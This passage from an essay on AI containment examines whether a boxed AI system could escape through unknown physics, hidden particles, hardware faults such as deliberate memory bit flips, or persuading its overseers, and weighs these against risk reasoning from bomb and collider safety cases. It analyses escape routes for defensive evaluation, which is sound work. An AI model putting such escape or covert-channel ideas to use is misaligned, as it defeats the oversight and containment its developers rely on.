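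That leak is slow, but a metal wall would not stop it. However, the builder could make it far slower without knowing that hidden photons exist. A cavity with this *Q* responds to a band only about 0.13 cycles per second wide, and *Particle Physics Driven by Quantum Technology* (2026) warns that even a small mismatch between two such cavities can greatly weaken the signal. Many computers already sweep their clock frequency back and forth by about half a percent to reduce radio interference, which spreads the power over a band tens of millions of times wider than the cavity can receive. The builder could vary the frequency at random, using a circuit that the system can't control.

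### Effects that need no listener

As Cohen's critic on the forum pointed out, a signal could have an effect without a listener if it moved something. It would still need a source and a coupling, and it would have to transfer enough energy or exert enough force to change something outside.

In the most common type of computer memory, each cell stores a bit as a charge of roughly 60,000 electrons, which the machine renews about 16 times a second. To change a bit from the next room, undiscovered particles would have to disturb about half of those electrons before the next renewal. Particles with energies of about 1 eV can typically free no more than one electron each, so the cell would have to absorb about 500,000 of them per second.

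Jaeckel and his co-authors estimated how far a hidden photon travels through dense matter before it is absorbed. In one example, with a mass of 0.003 eV and *χ* = 3 × 10⁻⁷, the absorption length was at least 5.3 billion kilometres. The solar limit now requires *χ* to be about 300 times smaller at that mass, which raises that minimum 90,000 times, to about 50 light years.

Even if the computer turned all of its 500 watts into hidden photons of this type and aimed them at one square metre of memory chips, a cell with a volume of one cubic micrometre would absorb about one hidden photon every five million years. Ordinary light of the same total power would easily deliver enough energy to disturb an exposed chip, if the chip's material absorbed light within a millimetre. To disturb the chip, hidden photons would have to interact with matter almost as strongly as light does, but then the wall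 would stop them.

A device that amplifies small disturbances needs much less energy. A particle detector can turn a single event into a large electrical pulse, and someone might have connected that pulse to an alarm or a motor. But such a device also responds to natural radiation, so its owner will usually have set it to ignore isolated events. And if it could respond to a new particle from a computer, it should normally respond to the same particle from the Sun. Sunlight at Earth delivers about 850 times as much power per square metre as a 500-watt computer does from five metres away. The Sun's hot interior is also much better suited to making such particles.

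A new force could move an object without the object absorbing a particle, but the limits on new long-range forces make it hard for a computer to push anything much. A constant push would also be useless for carrying out a plan, so the force would have to change when the program changed what the circuits were doing. A force that acts on mass would stay nearly constant, because a computer's mass hardly varies as it runs. A new force that acts on electron spins might change, but experiments have found none so far.

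### Carriers outside these limits

The figures for hidden photons depend on the assumption that their mixing with light is the same in the Sun as in a laboratory, which it may not be. *A solar origin of the XENON1T excess without stellar cooling problems* (2020) describes a model in which the mixing depends on the density of electrons and disappears in dense stars, although not in the Sun. In a different model where it also disappeared in the Sun, the solar limit would no longer apply. The direct ALPS II limit would still hold, but for a hidden photon with a mass of 10⁻⁴ eV it would allow about 2,000 times as many photons through the wall.

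A change in the mixing would not necessarily help a system escape. Chameleons are hypothetical particles whose mass increases with the density of their surroundings. Redondo and Ringwald explain that experiments that shine light through walls can't detect chameleons because they bounce off dense walls. Such a wall would also keep them inside the box.

Other particles might barely interact with light. *Status of the strong CP problem* (2026) notes that physicists would ideally identify an axion by measuring its effects on electrons and nuclei as well as on photons. Laser experiments provide little evidence about a particle that couples only to electron spins or to nuclei. The *g*⁴ rule would still apply if the same weak coupling governed the particle's emission and absorption, but the computer would produce the particle differently, and the receiver would have to be a different instrument.

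The system might also try to use existing particles instead of making its own. If dark matter is streaming through the room, a computer that deflected some of it could in principle leave a pattern in the stream. The computer would not need to produce any particles, but it would have to affect ones that pass through whole planets almost undisturbed. *The Post-Electromagnetic Era* (2025), which strongly favors unconventional ways to communicate, acknowledges that nobody has an experimental method for modulating or detecting signals in dark matter.

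The hardest case to exclude is a carrier that does not interact equally with all ordinary matter. The *g*⁴ rule gives such small numbers because the source, the wall and the receiver all consist of the same kinds of particles, which couple to the carrier equally weakly. A carrier could avoid this limit if it coupled strongly to some unusual state of matter that a processor can create and to something outside, but not to the wall. Radio waves are selective in this way, since they pass through a brick wall and drive a circuit tuned to their frequency. No experiment has found a new particle that behaves this way with the materials in a computer, and a signal would need a suitable receiver as well as a source. But the limits from lasers and the Sun do not rule out such a particle, because nobody has tested every state that a processor could produce.

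## Whether a confined system could discover physics that humans have missed

Even if a processor could produce an unknown carrier, the AI system would have to discover how to do this while confined. The discovery premise is that it could. How plausible this is depends on whether the system would need to find a new law, an unknown effect of known laws, or a quirk of the hardware, because each requires different evidence and a different amount of computation.

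To find a new law in existing data, the system needs a record that would have come out differently if the law were false. Goodspeed's accidental X-ray photograph was such a record, although he didn't recognise what it showed. The analysis can be easy once somebody has the right idea, but extra intelligence doesn't help without such a record.

A confined system could in principle discover an unknown effect of the known laws without new data, but deriving the effect can take more computation than any machine could supply.

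Finding a quirk of the hardware takes very little theory or calculation, but the system would have to act on its machine and observe the result, as the search that produced Thompson's circuit did.

### General relativity from three frames of video

The best-known claim about how much a mind could learn from very little data comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, forming a binary message. It stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. The message turns out to be a picture, and another arrives ten years later. One leading theory is that the pictures show objects in five-dimensional space. Its main rival is that they encode a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. The second picture rules out the automaton theory, the third shows how the objects accelerate,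 and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

The people in the story are like a boxed AI, since they live in a simulation run by beings who think far more slowly than they do. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity "as a hypothesis", though perhaps not the leading one, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

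Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of reasoning that considers every computable explanation of the data. An explanation that takes a program of *L* bits starts with a weight of about 2^−*L*, which then rises or falls according to how well the explanation predicted the data. One new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Three frames are plenty by that count, because at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel they contain about 22 million bits, while the equations of general relativity would probably fit into a few thousand. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence couldn't come close to the ideal.

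The computational physicist titotal, who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that almost none of those bits have any bearing on gravity. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. For two rival theories A and B,

*P*(A given data) / *P*(B given data) = [*P*(A) / *P*(B)] × [*P*(data given A) / *P*(data given B)].

If A and B predict the same data, the last ratio is 1, so the data cannot favour either, however intelligent the system is. Three frames at 30 per second cover a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple released from rest falls about two centimetres. The one-in-a-billion difference between Newton's and Einstein's theories would shift the apple by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the radius of an atom.

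According to titotal, the system would not even derive Newton's law of gravity from the frames. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, several billion times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, the attraction would move each apple about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an error in dividing by the apple's mass.) A webcam would show both apples falling straight down and not towards each other, which is most simply explained by masses not attracting. The apples could be falling because the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or because the camera is aboard an accelerating spacecraft. To arrive at Newton's law, the system would have to assume that something about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in view was just off screen.

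Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal asked readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, which nobody had programmed with either theory of gravity.

The best reply is that Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration. A theory can be considered because it is simple, before any data favour it. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, and a commenter on titotal's essay argued that Einstein's equations are short for anyone who already finds that geometry natural. titotal accepted that someone who knew what Einstein knew about light might call general relativity the simpler theory, but saw no way to get that knowledge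 from three pictures.

This reading makes the claim defensible but much less useful for an escape. General relativity would be on a list with an enormous number of false theories, and the system would need an experiment to distinguish it from them.

No real system would be limited to three frames, as titotal conceded. Companies train language models on physics textbooks, which contain general relativity. The concern for containment is a law that isn't in the textbooks, and Bayes' rule applies there too. If a theory that nobody has thought of fits every published measurement only as well as current physics does, those measurements are no evidence for it over current physics. The system would do better to look for results that physicists recorded but misinterpreted, such as those of Fermi's group, which mistook the products of fission for new heavy elements. Nobody knows how many such results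 remain, and a system trained on the whole literature might be better placed than any physicist to find them.

The people in Yudkowsky's story escape through the permitted output, though, rather than by using unknown physics. They persuade the simulators to give them internet access, learn from the simulators' own physics papers and pay somebody to mix the contents of some vials.

### Calculating what matter will do

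In a later essay, titotal raised a second objection, which applies to unknown effects. Someone can know the laws of physics without being able to calculate their consequences. The smallest unit of table salt has only 28 electrons, but storing their exact quantum state on a grid with ten points in each direction would take 10⁸⁴ numbers.

Physicists use approximations instead. titotal's example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, which determines the colour of an LED and is essential to how transistors work. For *N* electrons, the work grows roughly as *N*³ in one common method and as *N*⁴ in a more accurate one. If a supercomputer needed a minute to handle 100 electrons with the faster method, the times would be:

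| Electrons | Faster method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The faster method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. In a comparison that titotal cites, even a full version of the more accurate method is off by 7% for calcium oxide and 8% for diamond. These calculations are also for pure materials. A real chip contains impurities, and the system would have to know what they were.

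A defender of the discovery premise can answer that an escape needs only one effect, so the system doesn't have to predict every material to within 1%. It can concentrate on easy calculations, it may invent better approximations, and a rough answer may be enough to suggest what to try.

This is a good answer as long as the system can experiment. Researchers found superconductivity in ceramics by experiment, and theorists still can't agree on how to derive it. So titotal's objection is strongest against a plan in which an exotic effect has to work the first time, from calculation alone.

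### What AI systems had done in physics by late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were very good at deriving the consequences of known laws. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) is a set of 50 theoretical physics problems whose solutions nobody had published. According to the Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a world-class expert would typically need almost a day for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 at an average cost of under three dollars, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

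The physicists marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. The problems tested known methods, not the ability to discover something fundamentally new. The one problem Astra missed asked for the differential equation behind a given curve, which is more like finding a law than deriving a consequence from one. An ambiguity in the problem also made it harder.

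In early 2026, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues reported a previously unknown effect in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. They studied a process in which one gluon, a carrier of the strong force, turns into several others. Physicists had often presumed that the simplest contributions to this process were zero. The usual argument for this relies on choosing a convenient reference direction, but when the particles' momenta line up in a particular way, that choice isn't available and the contributions aren't zero.

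The paper gives explicit expressions for up to six particles, and the six-particle expression has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a simple formula for any number of particles in one special case, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. The proof took 12 hours, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), and the physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. A follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), concerns the same kind of process in gravity.

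This should worry a builder a little, because a standard argument that something couldn't happen had a loophole, and an AI system helped work out what happens in that case. But no computer could use the effect, because it requires momenta that are complex numbers or a spacetime with two dimensions of time.

AI systems have also designed experiments. The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues had a program search for new layouts for gravitational-wave detectors, and some of its designs outperformed human ones in simulation. Rana Adhikari, a LIGO physicist who worked with Krenn, estimated that the program's ideas could have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive if its builders had known about them. Because the program searched within a simulation of known optics, it could find new uses for known laws but not a new law.

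Other results concern whether existing theories are mathematically sound. *AI and Chiral Fermions* describes a 123-page paper in which Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist, extended a method for defining theories like that of the weak force on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous space. Craig proposed the strategy and consulted outside experts. Astra led the proof and ran checks that he and his colleagues suggested, some in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that another of its models had taken a significant step towards solving the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the type of theory physicists use for the strong force. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said they were satisfied two weeks later, and that the key insights appear to have come from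 people.

Claims of new physics need more care. Impact Lab's *When AI Stops Guessing and Starts Discovering* (2025) credited a neural network at Emory University with finding new physics in dusty plasma, a charged gas containing charged specks of dust. The network learned the forces between the specks from how they moved. It found, for example, that a leading speck attracts the one behind it, while the one behind repels the leader. Newton's third law still holds despite the apparent violation, because the surrounding gas takes up the difference. The network had described how known electric forces act in a complicated medium, so this too was an effect of known laws.

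The closest example of AI finding a law in existing data is a rediscovery of known physics. Researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi gave fairly simple AI methods particle data from the 1950s and 1960s, according to WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026). The methods recovered patterns that had taken physicists decades to identify. However, the researchers already knew that the data contained a pattern and what success would look like.

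The most ambitious claim came in November 2026, when *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. The theory gives a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, where the usual expansion gives an infinite one. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), Chandrasekaran worked on it with Astra for months, using about 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Astra helped with calculations and proofs. Chandrasekaran says that in his work with AI, the scientist chooses the question and the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter.

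Other physicists had not confirmed the theory by the end of November, and several were scathing. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* quotes Jonathan Oppenheim, who wrote that the paper solved none of the serious problems, and Hontas Farmer, who found no testable hypotheses in it. Even if the theory is right, it offers no obvious way for a confined system to escape. Chandrasekaran derives Einstein's equations, with small quantum corrections, as the theory's low-energy limit, and computers operate at low energies.

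None of these systems found a new fundamental law that an experiment confirmed. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that AI systems lack the critical skill of posing the right questions or inventing the principles that lead to a new theory. This offers limited reassurance about containment, because a system trying to escape would already have its question, which is how to affect something outside the room.

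### Experiments from inside the machine

A program can learn about the machine it runs on without knowing any physics. In 2014, computer scientists showed that repeatedly reading the same row of a memory chip can make neighbouring rows lose charge, which flips some of their bits. A program needs no special permission to cause these flips, and it can detect them by reading the neighbouring rows. The scientists found the fault in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, and other researchers soon used it to take control of a computer.

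That experiment works because the program receives the result. A signal that leaves the box normally produces no reply. Suppose one instruction sequence in a billion produces a usable emission, and running a sequence takes a millisecond and can send one bit. With feedback, the system could find a working sequence within 12 days and then send a 1,000-bit message in a second. Without feedback, it would have to send the whole message with every sequence, which would take 32 years, and a suitable receiver would have to be running when it reached the sequence that worked.

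Theory can partly replace the missing feedback. If the system understood its hardware well enough to narrow the billion sequences to a thousand, it could send the message using all of them in 17 minutes. Its knowledge of physics may therefore matter more than its reasoning ability.

### A system that has never seen physics

Builders can make discovery harder by controlling what the system learns. In an Arbital dialogue between Alice and Bob, Alice proposes keeping an AI that only answers questions in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob replies that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on the currents in the AI's transistors. Alice then adds three layers of simulation between the program and the machine, and withholds all information about the hardware. Bob objects that the system could manipulate whoever reads its answers, that it may deduce a lot from its own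 code, and that the timing of an answer also carries information.

Alice ends up with the theorem prover that Arbital uses elsewhere as its example of a safe box. The system may only output proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, a separate program checks each proof and reports a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees this might work but says it is now useless. He thinks such a machine would have advanced his own field by perhaps a month, because the hard part is thinking of the theorems. If Alice let the system suggest theorems, it would again have many ways to influence people.

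The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a general condition for keeping physical facts from a system. Its training data should be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like creatures with a silicon-based chemistry had built the AI, and where atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early theory in which electrons orbit the nucleus like planets. Write *W* for our physics and *W*′ for theirs. The condition is

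*P*(data given *W*) = *P*(data given *W*′),

and by Bayes' rule the system's odds between the two then stay exactly where they started. A program that learns Go only by playing against itself meets the condition, so davidad thinks it could become arbitrarily strong without learning any chemistry or virology. He claims this only for information coming in, and accepts that a computer's emissions can carry information out. His condition therefore weakens the discovery premise but does nothing for the walls.

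A library of human mathematics does not fully meet the condition. Its theorems are true however atoms behave, but people chose which ones to prove, often with physics in mind. The library includes a great deal about equations for heat and waves, curved four-dimensional spaces and the symmetry groups that describe particles. The Yang–Mills problem is officially a problem in mathematics, yet its statement comes directly from particle physics. Mathematicians in a Bohr universe would presumably have a different library. Theorems that a program generated mechanically from a few axioms would come much closer to meeting the condition.

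Even perfect data of this kind would not make the system assign our physics a probability of zero. The system could still think of general relativity, as Yudkowsky said, but would have no evidence for it.

Training on physics mainly gives a confined system a model of its physical confinement. From the training texts, it can learn that changing currents radiate, how memory chips store charge, what shielding blocks, and which anomalies remain unexplained. A system trained only on mechanically generated mathematics would have none of this information and little reason to suspect that it had physical surroundings.

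A builder also cannot remove the knowledge by disconnecting the network. The models did almost as well on TheoPhysEval without internet access, and *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* reports this as a possible sign that they had absorbed much of the scientific literature in training. To meet davidad's condition, a builder would have to leave physics out from the start, and the system would then be of little help with medicine or engineering.

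### Whether the hardware lets physics in anyway

A system trained only on mathematics runs on a physical computer, but it need not learn any physics from doing so. The result of a correct calculation depends only on its inputs. A program that multiplies 7 by 8 gets 56 whether it runs on silicon or on an abacus, so the answer contains no information about the hardware. davidad's second requirement is a sandbox that preserves this property, with error-correcting memory and no clock, network access or source of randomness.

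Commenters found some gaps. One pointed out that computers round off long fractions, so the order in which a machine adds a list of numbers can affect the last digits of the total. If eight processor cores each add an eighth of the list, the rounding errors can reveal how the machine divided the work. davidad replied that many features of computer arithmetic are natural enough for aliens to have chosen them too, but agreed that builders should filter out some that aren't. These clues reveal the computer's design, not the laws of physics, but a system looking for faults in its own hardware would need to know that design.

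Memory errors are another possible source of information about physics. davidad cites a rate of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours, and puts the training of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at one to three million device-hours. That implies at most 0.06 faults in the whole run. Running 100,000 processors for 100 days would take 240 million device-hours and, at the same rates, produce about 0.05 to 5 faults. A system could learn almost nothing from so few random errors.

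However, this estimate assumes that the faults happen by chance, and a program can cause them deliberately by reading the same row of memory repeatedly. It could then run any number of experiments, unless the error correction caught every flip. A neural network that only multiplies matrices in a fixed order can't choose which rows of memory to read, but a system that writes and runs its own programs often can. To keep physical information out, a builder would therefore have to restrict how the system uses the machine as well as what it reads.

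The system would mostly learn about memory chips from such experiments. The experiments could reveal a new physical law only if that law affected which bits flipped, and engineers have explained these flips with ordinary electromagnetism and quantum mechanics.

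## Judging a guarantee whose underlying theory may be wrong

Nobody can prove that a confined system won't escape through unknown physics, but a builder still has to decide whether to run one. The weak conclusion is only that the chance of such an escape is above zero. The strong conclusion, that she shouldn't rely on the box, depends on how large that chance is and how much harm an escape could do. Physicists faced a similar difficulty when they calculated that a bomb or a particle collider would not destroy the world.

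### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens (not, as before, a number of bits), and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

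*P*(X) = *P*(X given A) × *P*(A) + *P*(X given not A) × *P*(not A).

The report gives only *P*(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

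One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that biomedical journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other figure would be higher. Doubt could lower the estimate just as easily if the calculated risk were moderate.

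Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into parts. The theory must be adequate (T), the model that applies it to the case must be adequate (M), and the calculations must be correct (C):

*P*(A) = *P*(T) × *P*(M given T) × *P*(C).

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's theory of gravity is for a bridge. Physics is certainly incomplete, but that alone doesn't make *P*(T) zero for every containment guarantee. The theory is inadequate only if the gap matters inside the box, and the reach premise claims that it does. The effect and discovery premises then help determine *P*(X given not A).

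Ord and colleagues' main example of an inadequate model is Castle Bravo, which they explain by the lithium-7 story that Bates and Chadwick later found to be false. They accepted that their own paper might contain errors. They calculated that even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's figure was right, the best estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times what the report claimed.

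### An imaginary box

Suppose a builder calculates that her box has a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful leak in a year. This figure and the others in the table are invented only to show how the arithmetic works.

| State of her argument | Chance of this | Chance of a harmful leak in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | nearly 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| An unknown law matters in the box | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
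| She missed an effect of known laws or a quirk of the hardware | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| She made a mistake in the calculation | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |

The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 9,000. If the builder added enough shielding to make her calculated figure a thousand times smaller, the total would hardly change. On these numbers, unknown laws contribute less than a thousandth of the risk. Someone who thinks a new law is more likely to matter can change that row, but its product would have to be a thousand times larger to equal the product for missed effects and hardware.

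A small chance of error can also outweigh a calculated leak rate. In the earlier sealed-room example, the noisy support would carry about 0.00003 bits per second. Suppose there is also a probability *q* that the builder has overlooked a channel that carries one bit per second. The average leak through that channel is *q* bits per second, which exceeds the calculated leak once *q* is greater than about one in 33,000. The average is a little misleading, however, because the builder faces a small chance of losing 86,400 bits a day, not a slow, steady leak.

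A new argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the old one. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But building one shielded room inside another does not provide an independent argument against a new carrier. A carrier that passes through one metal wall because it barely interacts with matter will also pass through the other.

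### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists on the American bomb project considered whether a nuclear explosion might heat the air until its nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a calculation at Los Alamos in 1946, a year after the first test.

They compared how fast the hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. The loss comes mainly from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is too transparent to trap this radiation, so it escapes. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

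Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that collided with enough energy to touch would fuse and release 17.7 million electronvolts. The energy losses were still greater than the gains at every temperature, but at around 100 billion degrees they were only about 1.6 times as great.

A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin, and eight years later the designers of Castle Bravo misjudged its yield by more than a factor of two. But the argument didn't depend on that margin alone. To start the reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature, which was far beyond any bomb then under consideration. In a ball that large, the electrons would also lose extra energy by colliding with light. Later measurements suggest that nitrogen nuclei fuse less than half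 as readily as the three men had assumed.

Their analysis relied on known reactions. The three men acknowledged a remote possibility that the air could burn in a more complicated way, and they recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Like a builder's list of carriers, their list of reactions could have left out something unknown. Nielsen remarks that we can be glad the physicists made their mistake in the lithium calculation and not the nitrogen one.

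### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The safety case for the LHC relied less on theory. In some speculative theories, extra dimensions of space make gravity far stronger at short distances. If such a theory is true, the collider might make microscopic black holes, and critics asked whether one could sink into the Earth and consume it.

Physicists expect such a black hole to last only about 10⁻²⁷ seconds because, according to Stephen Hawking's theory, black holes radiate their energy away. However, no experiment has observed this radiation directly. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, reports that the collider's 2003 safety report relied on this evaporation, but its 2008 successor, responding to criticism, relied mainly on cosmic rays.

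In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano present the evidence that black holes evaporate, then assume they don't and examine in detail what would happen.

Cosmic rays provide a natural experiment, because some strike the Earth with more than enough energy to reproduce an LHC collision. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that over 3 × 10²² such rays have hit the Earth since it formed. Each of the collider's two main detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times.

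But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two colliding beams could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore consider where the fast ones would stop. Electrical forces would stop charged ones in the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived for billions of years. Neutral ones could escape the Sun but not a white dwarf, the extremely dense remains of a star.

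The danger would depend on the distance below which gravity became unusually strong. Giddings and Mangano found:

- below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter during the Sun's lifetime;
- above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

The two ranges overlap, so every case falls into at least one. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. Their growth estimate depends only on a black hole's pull on matter at a distance, so it holds whatever happens inside the black hole.

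Ord and colleagues praise this structure, in which the astronomical argument matters only if black holes fail to evaporate and also lose their electric charge, but they think the safety report should not settle the question. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the argument from white dwarfs depends on eight particular stars. It also covers only a certain range of energies. When physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to repeat the analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*.

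Physicists have been less careful when they speak about the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If only one such argument in a trillion were flawed, and a flaw left a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, the probability of disaster would be 10⁻²⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened, physicists calculated that its chance of making a form of matter that would consume the Earth was less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that calculation. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

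The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the wider argument overlooked a bias in its evidence. Our planet's survival is biased evidence of safety because nobody would be left to report its destruction. They corrected for this and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so the conclusion still held, though people had relied on a flawed argument for it.

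The claims about the first figure were also careless. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* recounts the physicist Adrian Kent's observation that the people who produced the figure took it to mean that running RHIC for 500 million years would be safe. But if the annual risk equalled their upper limit, the chance of disaster over that time would be about 63%.

### Whether a box has a natural experiment

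A builder would like the same sort of evidence that whatever her computer might do has already happened in nature. She has some for particular carriers; the solar limit on hidden photons is one example.

The absence of unknown physical effects in the record of existing computers is weaker evidence against such effects than it seems. Suppose ten billion processors had each executed a billion random instructions per second for 20 years, or about 6 × 10²⁷ instructions in total. If an unknown effect appeared only when a circuit held one particular pattern of 100 bits, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, patterns to try. The chance that any processor had hit the right one would be about one in 200, and someone would also have had to notice the effect.

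Evolution is a closer comparison, because natural selection is a search that tests its results on real matter. Over billions of years it has produced animals that communicate by light, sound, scent and electric fields, and some that sense the Earth's magnetism. No known organism uses a carrier that physicists can't explain, but this is weak evidence that no such carrier exists, because evolution can miss what is physically possible. For example, no known organism communicates by radio, though people built radio transmitters within decades of working out the theory.

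Cosmic rays are good evidence about colliders because a collision at a given energy behaves the same way whatever causes it. The LHC's collisions aren't chosen to destroy the Earth, but an AI system that wants to get out chooses its actions for that purpose, which changes *P*(X given not A). Suppose one hardware state in a trillion opens a channel, and the machine passes through a million states. The chance that it opens the channel is one in a million if it reaches those states at random, but close to one if the system has worked out which state it needs.

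An adversary also makes worst-case assumptions harder to use. Giddings and Mangano could replace each uncertain quantity with its most dangerous plausible value because they had a manageable number of them. A builder can do the same for the strength of a signal or the thickness of a wall, but not for a plan she hasn't thought of. She can still limit the resources available to carry out such a plan.

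### Whether the argument proves too much

An engineer might object that, by this reasoning, nothing she builds would be acceptable, since every bridge depends on physics too. Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that their method would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can completely rule out that doing so would destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel.

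Their answer does not carry over to a hostile AI system. Running one that might use an unknown channel is more dangerous than leaving it off, so the risks do not cancel. But containment doesn't cause this danger, and the system would be more dangerous without it. The argument from unknown physics is therefore a reason to hesitate before running the system, but it doesn't justify running it uncontained.

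The better reply is that traffic and wind don't search for a bridge's weak points, while a superintelligence could search for flaws in its box and understand physics better than the people who designed it. This difference matters, but it can raise the risk from unknown laws only so far. In the imaginary box, the chance that an unknown law mattered was 10⁻⁴. Even if the system were certain to find and exploit any such law, the product could rise only to 10⁻⁴, because the system can't create a law that doesn't exist. The same system would also be certain to exploit a missed effect or a hardware quirk, which would raise that product to 10⁻², so unknown laws would still account for only about 1% of the risk.

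A defender of the argument can also appeal to the stakes. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks people who dismiss a catastrophic risk should therefore bear a heavier burden of proof than those who raise it.

If every harmful leak from the imaginary box killed all eight billion people, an annual probability of 10⁻⁷ would amount to 800 expected deaths a year. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society accepted up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, with a world population of 6.5 billion, *P*(not A) × *P*(X given not A) would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If one safety argument in 10,000 was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no good argument for a figure that low, but they had no good argument for a higher one either.

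Someone could use this reasoning to prohibit almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price recognises this objection and replies that it is not relevant to AI, because experts' estimates of the risk are far from tiny. But those estimates cover all the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. They don't measure how likely a system is to escape through undiscovered physics, so they can't show that this particular risk is large enough for Price's reply to hold.

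The stakes are equally high for every other kind of failure, so the builder still has a thousand times as much reason to worry about a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴ as about one with a probability of 10⁻⁷.

### Security without quantum theory

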